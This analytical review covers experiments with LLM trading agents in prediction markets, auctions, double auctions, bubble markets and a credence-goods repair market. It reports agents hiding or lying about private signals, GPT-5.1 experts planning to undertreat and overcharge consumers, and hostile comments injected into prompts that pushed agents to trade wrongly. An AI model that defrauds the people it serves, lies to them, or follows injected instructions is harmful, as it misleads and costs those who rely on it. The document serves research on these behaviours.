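The newer models did better at every level except the hardest, where they made fewer large errors but didn't find the answer more often. At that level, 10.4% of their markets ended more than 0.9 from the right price, compared with 30.3% of all the January markets. Another 66.0% ended within 0.1 of 0.5, up from 37.6%. Since the first two traders should leave the price at 0.5, many of these markets may have been one inference away from the answer. But a trader 3 that ignored the others would also have left the price there, so the final price can't show how far the reasoning got.

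The models' training data almost certainly included the dirty faces puzzle. The January models described it fairly accurately when Galanis asked them to in a separate session, but none of them connected it to the question about sales figures when explaining their trades.

### Who earns the money

If the January agents had traded correctly, each would have earned £25 on average. Instead, they lost an average of £46 each, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. Trader 3, which could see the other traders' trades before making its own, earned about £20 on average, while trader 1 lost £58 and trader 2 lost £100.

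Capability raised an agent's profit mainly when it exceeded that of the others in the market. Galanis scored the eight models on a public index of general ability, where they ranged from 7 to 46. Each extra point in an agent's own score went with £14 more profit, and each extra point in the team's average with £11 less. An agent that improves by a point also raises the team's average by a third of a point, so it gains about £10, but if all three agents improve by a point, each gains about £3.

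These estimates are based on little data. In a team of identical models, an agent's own score always equals the average, so only the four mixed teams can separate the two effects. Each model in a mixed team also kept the same place in the trading order, so its skill is hard to separate from the advantage of its position.

Higher capability also made markets more accurate on average, mainly by preventing extreme errors, but it barely changed accuracy in the typical market. In the Kyle market, by contrast, agents with reasoning already ordered close to the right amount. The calculation here involves what other traders know, whereas in the Kyle market it involves only the trader's own information and the market's depth.

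### Agents that withhold but don't plan

Agents could post public comments in half of the markets. If they had all posted their signals honestly and believed one another, even the very hard version would have been simple. But comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, even though the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small one. Longer markets and instructions to think ahead also had no detectable effect on average.

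Economic theory also predicts that none of this would have an effect, but that prediction applies to traders who would have found the right price anyway. These agents often didn't, so the lack of an effect suggests that they made little use of the extra opportunities.

Feedback didn't improve accuracy either. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the agents a summary of the results from the first wave, for example that trader 3 earns the most and that comments don't affect accuracy. But the summary included no advice on inferring signals from prices, so this was a weak test of whether agents can learn from experience.

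The comments were of little use because agents concealed their signals. An agent that announces its signal early lets the others trade on it before its own next turn, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Agents concealed the most in round 1, and more at the harder levels. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, but this is weak evidence of secrecy because private reasoning naturally takes more space than a public remark.

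Honesty increased in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The increases in rounds 3 and 6 also occurred in markets that lasted nine rounds, where the agent trading in round 6 will trade again in round 9 and still has a reason to hide its signal. A plan to reveal the truth once it can no longer hurt the agent therefore does not seem to explain these earlier increases.

Traders 1 and 2 made the opposite mistake. In a six-round market they trade for the last time in rounds 4 and 5, after which they lose nothing by being honest, yet they were hardly more open on those turns than usual. The agents seem to have reacted to the rounds that the prompt mentioned as possible endings, without working out when their own trading would end. Trader 3 always trades in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern could also come from trader 3's place in the trading order, which would not involve planning around a last turn either.

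Agents who had read the first wave's findings withheld information or lied more often. One of those findings was that comments don't affect accuracy, which may have made openness seem pointless, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### The winner's curse

A bidder in a sealed auction has to reason about the other bidders without seeing their bids. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has its own estimate of that worth. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest estimate is usually too high. A bidder who ignores this can win and pay more than the field is worth, which is called the winner's curse.

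Suppose n estimates are spread evenly within a distance e of the true value, so that they fall in a range 2e wide. On average they divide the range into n + 1 equal gaps, which puts the highest estimate 2e/(n + 1) below the top of the range. It therefore exceeds the true value by

e − 2e/(n + 1) = e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With four bidders and e = 18, that is 18 × 3/5 = 10.8. If everyone bid their own estimate and the winner paid its own bid, the winner would lose 10.8 on average, or 13.5 with seven bidders. Bidders need to be more cautious when they have more rivals, because beating six rivals is a stronger sign of an overestimate than beating three.

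Losses are smaller in a second-price auction because the winner pays the runner-up's bid, and the second-highest of four estimates exceeds the true value by only 3.6 on average.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents bid in both kinds of auction. Each agent saw a noisy estimate of the common value and had to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the winner's average profit and how often the winner made a profit.

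| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners in profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

People show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, in which winners of first-price auctions lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. The size of the losses isn't comparable, because the values and the noise differed. Cohen and Li report that the curse persists in people despite high stakes and moderate experience, and that managers of construction firms with years of real bidding experience did no better in the laboratory than students.

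GPT-4o bid below its estimates. In the common-value set-up that Shah and colleagues describe, the true value lay between 20 and 29, and an estimate could be off by up to 20. Given those ranges, the winner of a first-price auction with four bidders would have lost 12 by bidding its estimate, whereas GPT-4o lost 2.54.

A model can bid lower without understanding the winner's curse, because bidders in a first-price auction shade their bids anyway to leave themselves a profit. With four bidders, one who treated the estimate as its own private value would bid about three quarters of it and lose about 2.9 here, close to what GPT-4o lost. With seven bidders, the same rule would lose about 9.4, well above GPT-4o's 5.55, so the model wasn't simply following the rule. A bidder who knew the range of values could also avoid any loss by bidding 20.

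### Does a reasoning model avoid the curse?

Shah and colleagues tested five models in auctions with three bidders and measured how far bids deviated from a theoretical benchmark. The newest model was GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025. In first-price auctions with private values, where winning reveals nothing about what the item is worth to the winner, its bids were off by 0.08% on average, compared with 27.6% for GPT-4o. In first-price auctions with a common value, the deviations were 30.2% for GPT-5-mini and 60.0% for GPT-4o. In second-price auctions with a common value, they were 14.8% and 40.6%.

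GPT-5-mini's skill at bidding therefore didn't fully carry over to auctions where it had to infer something from winning. Its common-value figures come from only 30 bids per format, and the measure counts bids that are too low as well as too high. Shah and colleagues report winners' profits by number of bidders only for GPT-4o, so it's unclear how much money GPT-5-mini would lose to the winner's curse.

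Experience and a more open auction might each reduce the winner's curse. GPT-4o didn't improve over 15 rounds of private-value auctions, even though it saw all the earlier bids and its own profits. In people, an ascending auction can weaken the curse, because bidders see when their rivals drop out and can revise their estimates. GPT-4o bid almost perfectly in the ascending auctions of Shah and colleagues, but those used private values, so the remaining bidders couldn't learn anything from a rival's exit about what the item was worth to them. Testing whether the format reduces the curse for LLM agents would require an ascending auction with a common value.

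### Who sets the quotes?

A market maker faces much the same problem as a bidder in a common-value auction, because in the Glosten-Milgrom model it must set its spread in advance to allow for what each order would reveal. A cursed market maker would treat orders as uninformative, quote too narrow a spread and lose money to informed traders.

These experiments don't show whether a language model would make this mistake, because none of them has a language model quote prices to informed traders. In the markets of Tran and Yu, Galanis, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a fixed formula sets the prices and the LLM agents only trade against it. Liu and colleagues trained their market makers with reinforcement learning.

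The closest evidence comes from trained programs other than LLMs. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) trains several competing market makers with reinforcement learning in a simulated order book. Informed traders buy more often when the price is below the asset's true value and sell more often when it is above. The market makers differ in how much information they have about that value and in how averse they are to holding a large position. They earn the spread and a small rebate on each trade.

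Informed trading hurt the market makers most when only a small share of the order flow was informed. As that share grew, the market makers' profits tended to rise, though unevenly. In Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin's explanation, a few informed traders can exploit a wrong price without correcting it, but many of them push it towards the true value, so the market makers post fewer wrong quotes for others to exploit.

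These programs learned their quotes from repeated gains and losses. A prompted agent would have to work them out by reasoning, including the step that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini handled poorly in common-value auctions. But algorithmic market makers also struggle to learn competitive prices, according to work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) that Galanis cites. A wide spread from an automated market maker could therefore be a sensible defence against informed traders or a sign of weak competition.

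## Why do prices in LLM markets fail to settle at the right level?

Prices in markets of LLM agents can be wrong even without fraud, collusion, or hidden signals for traders to infer from one another. Some of these markets never reach the price at which supply equals demand. In others, an asset's price stays far from its value, and in some, every agent makes the same mistake at once.

### Haggling by the cent

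In 1962, Vernon Smith showed that people in a double auction find the competitive price within a few rounds, even though each knows only their own limit price. Jia and Yuan (2024) repeated the experiment with language models in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, but the models did not reach equilibrium. Struski and colleagues tried the experiment again with newer models.

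The 11 buyers have limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, as do the 11 sellers. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so in theory there should be six trades at that price. Each market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns, and each model traded in ten markets. The table compares the first round with the fifth. Dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

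| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | Not reported |

GPT-5.4's first-round trades averaged exactly $2.00, the right price, but individual trades typically missed it by about 40 cents. Only GPT-5.4-mini improved steadily, as people did, and its final prices were still more than three times as dispersed as theirs. The human figures come from a single session and include no measure of efficiency, so the claim that people do better is based on prices, though decades of later experiments with people support it.

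Struski and colleagues attribute the failure to how the agents haggle. Most agents improved the best offer by one cent at a time, which keeps almost all of the potential profit but risks running out of time. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes about 200 turns, or two thirds of a round, for one trade. GPT-5.4 nearly always waited until the gap had closed. In its worst round, it made 2.2 trades on average and realised 36% of the possible gains. The two most valuable trades would have provided 60%, so there were too few trades, and the wrong traders probably made them.

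Gemini 3.1 Pro was more willing to trade and accepted gaps of about $0.50. But a buyer who accepts the current ask pays whatever price the last seller happened to name, which may explain why Gemini's prices were so scattered. GPT-5.4-mini was in between, with buyers accepting gaps of around $0.25 while sellers mostly waited.

The agents also gave too much weight to the first offer. With GPT-5.4, after one side made the first offer, the first trader on the other side almost always offered its own limit, which left it no profit. It could have started with a better price for itself and conceded later.

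The instructions may be partly responsible. The prompt told buyers to pay the lowest possible price and sellers to get the highest, without mentioning that holding out for a better price risks missing a trade. It said that a cap on orders could end the round but didn't give the number, although agents could have estimated it from the numbered history of earlier rounds. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might produce more trades, but point out that a market loses gains until it converges.

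The researchers also warn against concluding from the GPT-5.4-mini result that smaller models trade better, because they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. The results matter for research on seller collusion because Gemini's average price was 9% to 13% above equilibrium from the second round on, even though its sellers had no agreement.

### An asset worth 14

The usual benchmark for a share's price is its fundamental value, which is what its future payments are worth. A bubble is a price well above that value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested LLM agents in a laboratory market known to produce bubbles when people trade in it.

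Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. At the end, each share converts into 14 units of cash. Holding 14 units of cash earns 0.70 in interest per period, the same as the average dividend on one share, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. They also ran 19 markets with people. The typical distances below are the square roots of their average squared deviations from 14.

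| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 0.7 | Close to value |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 0.9 | Close to value |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | 1.8 | Fell below value, then recovered |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 15.17 | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below value |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 5.1 | Rise without a crash |
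| People | 31.31 | 20.7 | Large bubbles |

The figures for GPT-3.5 conflict. Its prices reportedly stayed between 14 and 20 and averaged 16.48, so they could not typically have been 5.1 away from value. Whichever figures are correct, prices in even the worst LLM markets were much closer to value than prices in the human markets.

People received the same information about the final conversion price, but that was not enough to keep their prices near it. The LLM agents' prompt repeated the conversion price several times and warned against paying more than 14 near the end, so an agent could do well by trusting that number without having to predict what other traders would pay.

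Mixing the models made the result less predictable. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four agents of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third developed a clear bubble, which peaked lower than the bubbles in the human markets. Three runs are too few to estimate how often mixed markets would produce bubbles.

### The same model in an overpriced market

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) found bubbles with GPT-4o, but prices had stayed close to value when Henning and colleagues used the same model in their market. Much of the difference must therefore come from the experimental designs.

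The share in Lopez-Lira's market pays $1.40 per round on average and cash again earns 5%, so the share's fundamental value is 1.40/0.05 = $28. But the market has no announced end and no final payment. Two of the eight agents are ordinary investors, two are optimists who believe the price should be higher, two are market makers and two are speculators. The starting price is either twice or half the fundamental value.

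When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28 within the 15 rounds. When it started at $56, it stayed well above $28, and many agents' estimates of the value stayed high too. This is also underreaction, in which a price moves too little in response to what traders could work out.

Henning and colleagues told every agent to maximise its earnings, whereas Lopez-Lira gave agents different roles. The optimists had a reason to buy above $28. The market makers were told to quote just below and above the current price and to profit from the spread, not from price changes, so they tended to support the current price, whatever it was. Half of the agents therefore had little reason to correct an overpriced market. The group included no pessimists, which helps explain why prices recovered from below but not from above.

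Lopez-Lira found that agents followed their assigned strategies even at a loss, so a bubble in such a market is stronger evidence about the choice of roles than about how GPT-4o would trade for profit.

The agents may also have found the value harder to identify. Lopez-Lira's sample prompt marks the fundamental value as unavailable, and the agent has to calculate it from the dividend and the interest rate. The speculator does this correctly. But without a final payment, it can't count on getting $28 back for a share, so its profit depends more on what others will pay.

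The two experiments also differ in what they test, because the agents in Henning's markets could create a bubble themselves, while Lopez-Lira started the price at double the asset's value and watched whether the agents would bring it down. In at least one market, they did. The sample prompt comes from a market that also started at $56 and was trading at $28 one round later. Lopez-Lira doesn't report how often each outcome occurred across repeated runs, so the market that stayed overpriced is only an example and can't be used to estimate how often such markets fail to correct.

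In slides from November 2025, Lopez-Lira describes a market where two agents had instructions to influence others through messages and four had instructions to follow the crowd. Even with this manipulation, the price rose only from $28 to $30.80, 10% above value, before falling back. However, the market lasted just five rounds.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

If one trader overestimates a share's value and another underestimates it, their orders partly offset each other. These errors cancel more fully in a larger market, even though there are more of them. But they don't cancel when traders make the same mistake.

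Suppose each trader's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two traders have correlation ρ. The average error of N traders then has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as the number of traders grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* estimates these quantities from the orders of seven models in 64 trading scenarios. The error is the part of an order that a linear response to the gap between price and value doesn't explain. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 of that would remain however many traders there were, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models' errors. Eight traders would reduce the variance to 0.0114. If their errors were independent, it would fall to 0.0026, and adding more traders could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

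### When commentary turns the market around

The paper's market simulations show that agreement among agents can make prices more or less accurate. The asset's value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to 90 after two thirds. LLM agents see the price and a noisy signal of the value, and trade alongside noise traders. Each market uses copies of a single model. Tracking error, the average distance between price and value, measures the market's accuracy.

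With an accurate signal, the tracking error fell steadily for every model as LLM agents replaced noise traders. For each unit of difference between price and value, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.51 units, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 1.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.15. The models that traded more strongly on the mispricing had smaller remaining errors.

The researchers then added eight market comments to every agent's prompt in every round. Mixed, generic comments did little harm, and every order still pushed the price towards the asset's value. In the hostile version, all eight comments claimed the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate.

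Suppose the value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. An agent that trusts the signal buys, but one that accepts the comments estimates the value at about 92 to 96 and sells, which moves the price further from 120. Since every agent reads the same comments, adding more agents adds more selling.

The tracking error now rose steeply with the share of LLM agents. In a market of only LLM agents, it was five to seven times as high as in a market of only noise traders. The table shows the results for these all-LLM markets, along with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers people prefer.

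| Model | Arena score | Tracking error, accurate signal | Orders in the right direction, hostile comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1330 | 1.33 | 68% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1378 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1467 | 2.10 | 42% |

Sonnet's orders were wrong more often than right, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it reasoned badly. The agents had to weigh a noisy signal against eight unanimous sources, with no independent way to check which was correct. The comments also contained an instruction, so a model could do worse by following it more faithfully. The experiment shows that a shared falsehood can make useful traders harmful, but the agents had little chance to detect it.

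### Do better models create riskier markets?

The table gives only limited support to the paper's title. The more capable models did worse in both conditions, but the condition with an accurate signal covered only three models from two companies, and the hostile condition replaced one of them with a close relative. The hostile markets ran only three times for each combination of model and LLM share. In the accurate condition, even the weakest result was an improvement on noise traders, and the paper attributes the differences between models to how boldly they traded, not to correlated errors.

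The main evidence for the title comes from the seven-model panel. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. Average capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 47% to 58% of the variation in that correlation, but sharing a company made no significant difference by itself. Buying models from several providers may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

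But seven models produce only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance is probably overstated. The errors the paper counts can also include sensible reactions to price trends or analysts' views, which the scenarios varied. More capable models might agree with each other more only because they respond to this information more consistently.

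The variance that remains in a large market is ρσ², so risk can fall even as the correlation ρ rises, if better models make smaller errors. The paper acknowledges this but doesn't show that ρσ² rises with capability. Its market simulations can't show this either, because each LLM population consists of identical copies rather than different models with correlated errors.

The formula allows for the title's claim that better models *can* create riskier systems. But the simulations show only that copies of one model, when all given the same false commentary, can make prices less accurate than random traders do. To show that capability itself raises the risk, researchers would need to compare weaker and stronger models in the same market while holding their instructions and the boldness of their orders constant.

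## What happens when the seller alone knows what the buyer needs?

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call such a service a credence good. The seller knows what the buyer needs, but the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they bought the right thing. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. It also covers medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

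*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses a garage to illustrate three kinds of fraud. In undertreatment, the mechanic does too little and the car still doesn't work. In overtreatment, the mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs. In overcharging, the repair is right but the bill includes work the mechanic never did, such as replacing a filter. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, while overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, unless fear of it keeps buyers away.

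Dulleck and colleagues built a laboratory market in which sellers could commit these frauds, and tested it on 936 people. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) put GPT-5.1 agents into nearly the same market.

### Prices that make honesty pay

Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. Each expert posts two whole-number prices, one per treatment. Each consumer then picks an expert or stays out, and staying out is worth 1.6. An expert without customers earns nothing. Under honest treatment, a problem costs 4 to solve on average, so each visit creates an average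 gain of 6, for a total of 24 per round if all four consumers visit.

With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment solves the problem half the time, so a consumer who pays p expects 5 − p. This beats 1.6 only if p is 3 or less. Competition therefore pushes the higher price down to 3, which leaves the consumer 2 and the expert 1. The market earns 12, half of what it could earn.

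A verifiability rule makes experts charge the price of the treatment they actually give. This prevents overcharging and lets consumers predict the treatment from the prices. At prices of 5 and 7, the expert's markup (price minus cost) is 3 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so a consumer should expect the cheap one. If the two prices differ by exactly 4, as the costs do, the markups are equal. The expert then has no reason to choose the wrong treatment, and the theory assumes that it will be honest. Competition leads to prices of 3 and 7, with a markup of 1 on each. The consumer pays 5 on average and is left with a surplus of 5.

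A liability rule makes experts solve the problem. They still charge the higher price every time, but competition lowers that price to 5, so the consumer again keeps 5. In theory, the two rules work equally well.

### A single visit

Erlei and Meub ran 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of three rules and four objectives. The default expert had no stated objective. Each of the others was told to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the consumer, or to maximise the two players' total payoff. Consumers could not see these instructions. The table shows the average prices of the cheap and the expensive treatment, and the share of consumers who visited an expert.

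| Expert's objective | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 5 and 8, no visits | 4 and 7, all visited | 8 and 8, all visited |
| Own payoff | 5 and 7, no visits | 5 and 9, no visits | 8 and 8, all visited |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, no visits | 6 and 8, no visits | 6 and 8, all visited |
| Total payoff | 2 and 6, nearly all visited | 2 and 3, all visited | 2 and 6, all visited |

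At the default experts' prices of 5 and 8, a consumer who gets the cheap treatment at the higher price has an expected payoff of 5 − 8 = −3, compared with an average of 3.5 under honest treatment. A consumer therefore does better by visiting than by staying out only if the chance of honest treatment is at least 71%. The consumers were right to stay away, because both the default and the self-interested experts always planned to defraud them.

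Each expert saw the problems of all four consumers and chose a treatment and a price for each of them before the consumers decided whom to visit. The reported fraud is therefore fraud the experts planned, and it harmed no one in the markets that no consumer entered.

Experts told to maximise the total payoff planned to treat consumers honestly, and they charged so little that they lost money on average. Consumers who visited them did well but took a risk, because they could not rule out from what they saw that the expert was selfish. At prices of 2 and 6, a consumer facing a selfish expert would lose 1 on average.

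Under verifiability, consumers seem to have responded to how high the prices were, not to what the two prices implied about treatment. No consumer visited the self-interested experts, who charged 5 and 9. Those prices give equal markups of 3, which in theory lead to honest treatment and an expected payoff of 3 for the consumer. They all went to the default experts, who charged 4 and 7, even though those prices make the cheap treatment more profitable and leave the consumer an expected payoff of 1, less than the value of staying out. Avoiding the self-interested experts turned out to be wise. Those experts planned to undertreat despite the equal markups, so the assumption that an expert with nothing to gain from fraud will be honest failed for these agents.

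Liability solved the participation problem for every objective. But the default and self-interested experts charged 8, above the competitive prediction of 5. Dulleck and colleagues calculate that a seller without competitors would charge 8, because that is the highest price a consumer would accept. In a single round no expert can punish another for undercutting, so these high prices are not collusion in the strict sense. When people competed under liability for 16 rounds, they charged 5.42 on average, and GPT-5.1's price might also have fallen with repetition.

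### Consumers return, and so does the fraud

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each version. They left out liability because it had already brought every consumer into the market. Each agent received a growing record of prices, its own choices and its own payoffs. A consumer whose problem remained unsolved could see the loss, and so could tell after the visit that it had been undertreated.

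Competition now lowered prices. With self-interested experts and no rule, almost nobody visited at first, but the experts cut their prices within a few rounds, and most consumers visited from around the fourth round. The higher price settled between about 4 and 6. At those prices, a consumer who always gets the cheap treatment expects a payoff from 1 down to −1. The experts undertreated every customer with a big problem, so consumers would have done better to stay away unless the price fell to 3, and it never did.

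Erlei and Meub argue that fraud persisted because consumers looked at price levels and ignored markups. This explanation fits the markets with verifiability best. In markets without a rule, no pair of prices can commit an expert to honesty, so consumers lose nothing by ignoring markups. Their mistake in those markets was accepting too high a price.

Markups do matter under verifiability. When consumers couldn't identify experts, the default experts that attracted customers charged an average of 2.73 for the cheap treatment and 5.49 for the expensive one. They earned 0.73 by giving the cheap treatment and would have lost 0.51 by giving the expensive one, and they undertreated every customer with a big problem. At a price of about 2.7, consumers get 2.3 on average even if experts always undertreat big problems. That is better than staying out, but less than half of the 5 they would get from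 honest treatment at prices of 3 and 7.

An expert cannot solve this problem alone if consumers look only for low prices. An expert that posts prices of 3 and 7 to make its honesty credible will lose customers to a rival that posts 3 and 5, even though the rival has a reason to undertreat them.

### Did reputation help?

In half of the 16-round markets, each expert kept the same label throughout, so a consumer could avoid an expert that had served it badly. In the other half, the program shuffled the labels every round. Consumers knew only their own history with an expert, not other consumers' experiences.

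A selfish expert has no reputation to protect in round 16, the last round. If everyone expects fraud then, an expert gains nothing from honesty in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Erlei and Meub therefore predict that reputation will have no effect. But in the version with people, Dulleck and colleagues find further equilibria in which experts often treat consumers properly in the early rounds, because consumers can reward a good expert by coming back.

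Over 16 rounds, reputation seemed to raise the market's total income from 234 to 322 with default experts and to lower it from 244 to 156 with self-interested ones. Erlei and Meub attribute part of the gain to default experts being more honest when consumers could identify them. They point out that consumers in the self-interested markets kept visiting experts at a loss to themselves.

But the published averages suggest that uneven draws of big and small problems caused most of the difference. With or without reputation, self-interested experts gave every customer with a big problem the cheap treatment, which solves only small problems, so they should have solved about half of all problems in both cases. The consumers' profits imply that the experts solved 69% without reputation and 48% with it. Consumers couldn't have caused this gap by choosing when to visit, because they didn't know which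 problem they had.

The last column of the table shows what total income would be at the same participation and treatment rates if there were equal numbers of big and small problems.

| Experts | Consumers who visited | Undertreatment | Problems solved, implied by profits | Total income reported | Total income with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no reputation | 77% | 99.8% | 63% | 234 | 172 |
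| Default, reputation | 88% | 86.7% | 77% | 322 | 203 |
| Own payoff, no reputation | 67% | 100% | 69% | 244 | 162 |
| Own payoff, reputation | 78% | 100% | 48% | 156 | 172 |

With even odds, reputation adds about 31 for default experts instead of 88, and about 10 for self-interested experts instead of the reported loss of 88. Both gains come from higher participation, and the gain for default experts also comes from somewhat less undertreatment.

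The number of observations in Erlei and Meub's regressions also suggests uneven draws. With even odds, at least one of the four consumers should have a big problem in 15 rounds out of 16. That would give about 1,800 observations of how default experts planned to treat big problems, but the regression has 1,464. A shortfall this large is very unlikely if every market drew its problems independently, so the markets may have shared some draws. In that case, the regressions also overstate the statistical significance of their results.

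The same adjustment removes the apparent harm from verifiability. Without reputation, markets with default experts earned 234 with no rule and 129 with verifiability. With even odds, the figures would be about 172 and 191. Rerunning every version with the same sequence of problems would separate the effects of the rules from those of the draws. The undertreatment rates are more reliable than the income figures because they count only consumers with big problems.

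### People in the same market

The human participants were students, who also played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four consumers. The table compares them with the LLM agents in markets with no rule and no reputation. An active expert is one with at least one customer in a given round.

| Experts | Consumers who visited | Customers per active expert | Price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
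|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 1.54 | 5.35 | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1, default | 77% | 3.03 | 4.66 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 3.19 | 3.95 | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 3.90 | 4.37 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100% | 3.48 | 3.43 | 6% | 7% |

LLM agents paid less than people, and a single expert usually served almost the whole market. Erlei and Meub also describe participation as substantially higher among LLM agents. It was higher when experts had fairness or total-payoff objectives, but fewer consumers visited self-interested LLM experts than visited human experts, both without reputation and with it (78% against 85%).

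The concentration is partly a result of the design, because all four consumers in an LLM market are copies of one model with the same instructions and so tend to prefer the same offer. Human consumers differ from one another, and in this market they made 68% of their visits to a seller with the lowest price for the expensive treatment.

The use of copies also helps explain why LLM fraud was close to either 0% or 100%, because a market of four identical experts can't contain the mix of behavior found among human sellers. In a version where each consumer faced only one seller, with no rule and no reputation, Dulleck and colleagues found that 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds and 29% always gave the cheap one.

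People responded more to the rules than the default GPT-5.1 agents did. Human sellers' undertreatment rate was 73% without verifiability, 53% with it, and 36% when consumers could also identify sellers. Default GPT-5.1 experts undertreated more than 99% of big problems in both settings with verifiability. Human sellers seldom used equal markups either, but human consumers adapted their choices. Under verifiability, they paid less attention to the price of the expensive treatment and more to the price of the cheap one, as the theory recommends. They also reacted to bad experiences. In the markets with one seller per consumer and no liability, 57% visited a seller after a round with sufficient treatment, but only 32% did after undertreatment.

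Overall efficiency is hard to compare between people and LLM agents because the baselines differ. Human sellers without customers received 1.6, while LLM sellers without customers received nothing. Erlei and Meub therefore report efficiency of 13% for people and 47% for default agents, although total income per round was almost the same, at 14.28 and 14.60. Applying the LLM market's payoffs and even odds to both groups' behaviour gives about 12.4 per round for people, 10.7 for default agents and 10.1 for self-interested ones. On that basis, people did slightly better than LLM agents without a social objective.

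### Writing honesty into the prompt

Giving experts a one-sentence objective about fairness or total payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment. In the 16-round markets with no rule, experts with either objective raised total income to between 343 and 355, out of a possible 384. Even allowing for uneven draws, no rule or reputation system that Erlei and Meub tested over 16 rounds had a comparable effect.

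Instructing experts to care only about fairness can encourage wasteful treatment. Under verifiability and without reputation, experts with this instruction overtreated 39% of small problems. The prices in their successful offers averaged 4.2 for the cheap treatment and 6.4 for the expensive one. For a small problem, the cheap treatment would have left the consumer with 5.8 and the expert with 2.2, a gap of 3.6. The expensive treatment left them with about 3.6 and 0.4, which narrowed the gap to about 3.1 by making both worse off.

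Honesty can also lose the seller money. Experts told to maximise total payoff lost about 60 per market over 16 rounds when there was no rule, so a business would have little reason to deploy them. Under verifiability, fair experts earned more than self-interested ones, at 0.85 versus 0.54 per round without reputation and 1.15 versus 0.85 with it. But all four experts in a market had the same objective. A fair expert charging 4.2 might not survive among selfish rivals that charge 2.7, especially if consumers look only at prices.

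The default agent's dishonesty is harder to interpret. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that language models often show a concern for fairness in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Models tend to reject low offers unless told to act as pure maximisers. GPT-5.1 cheated in the credence market without any such instruction, but except under liability, the prompt reminded every expert that it had no legal obligation to solve the consumer's problem. The prompt also used the neutral labels "Player A" and "Player B", so the result may not carry over to a model that acts as a doctor or mechanic.

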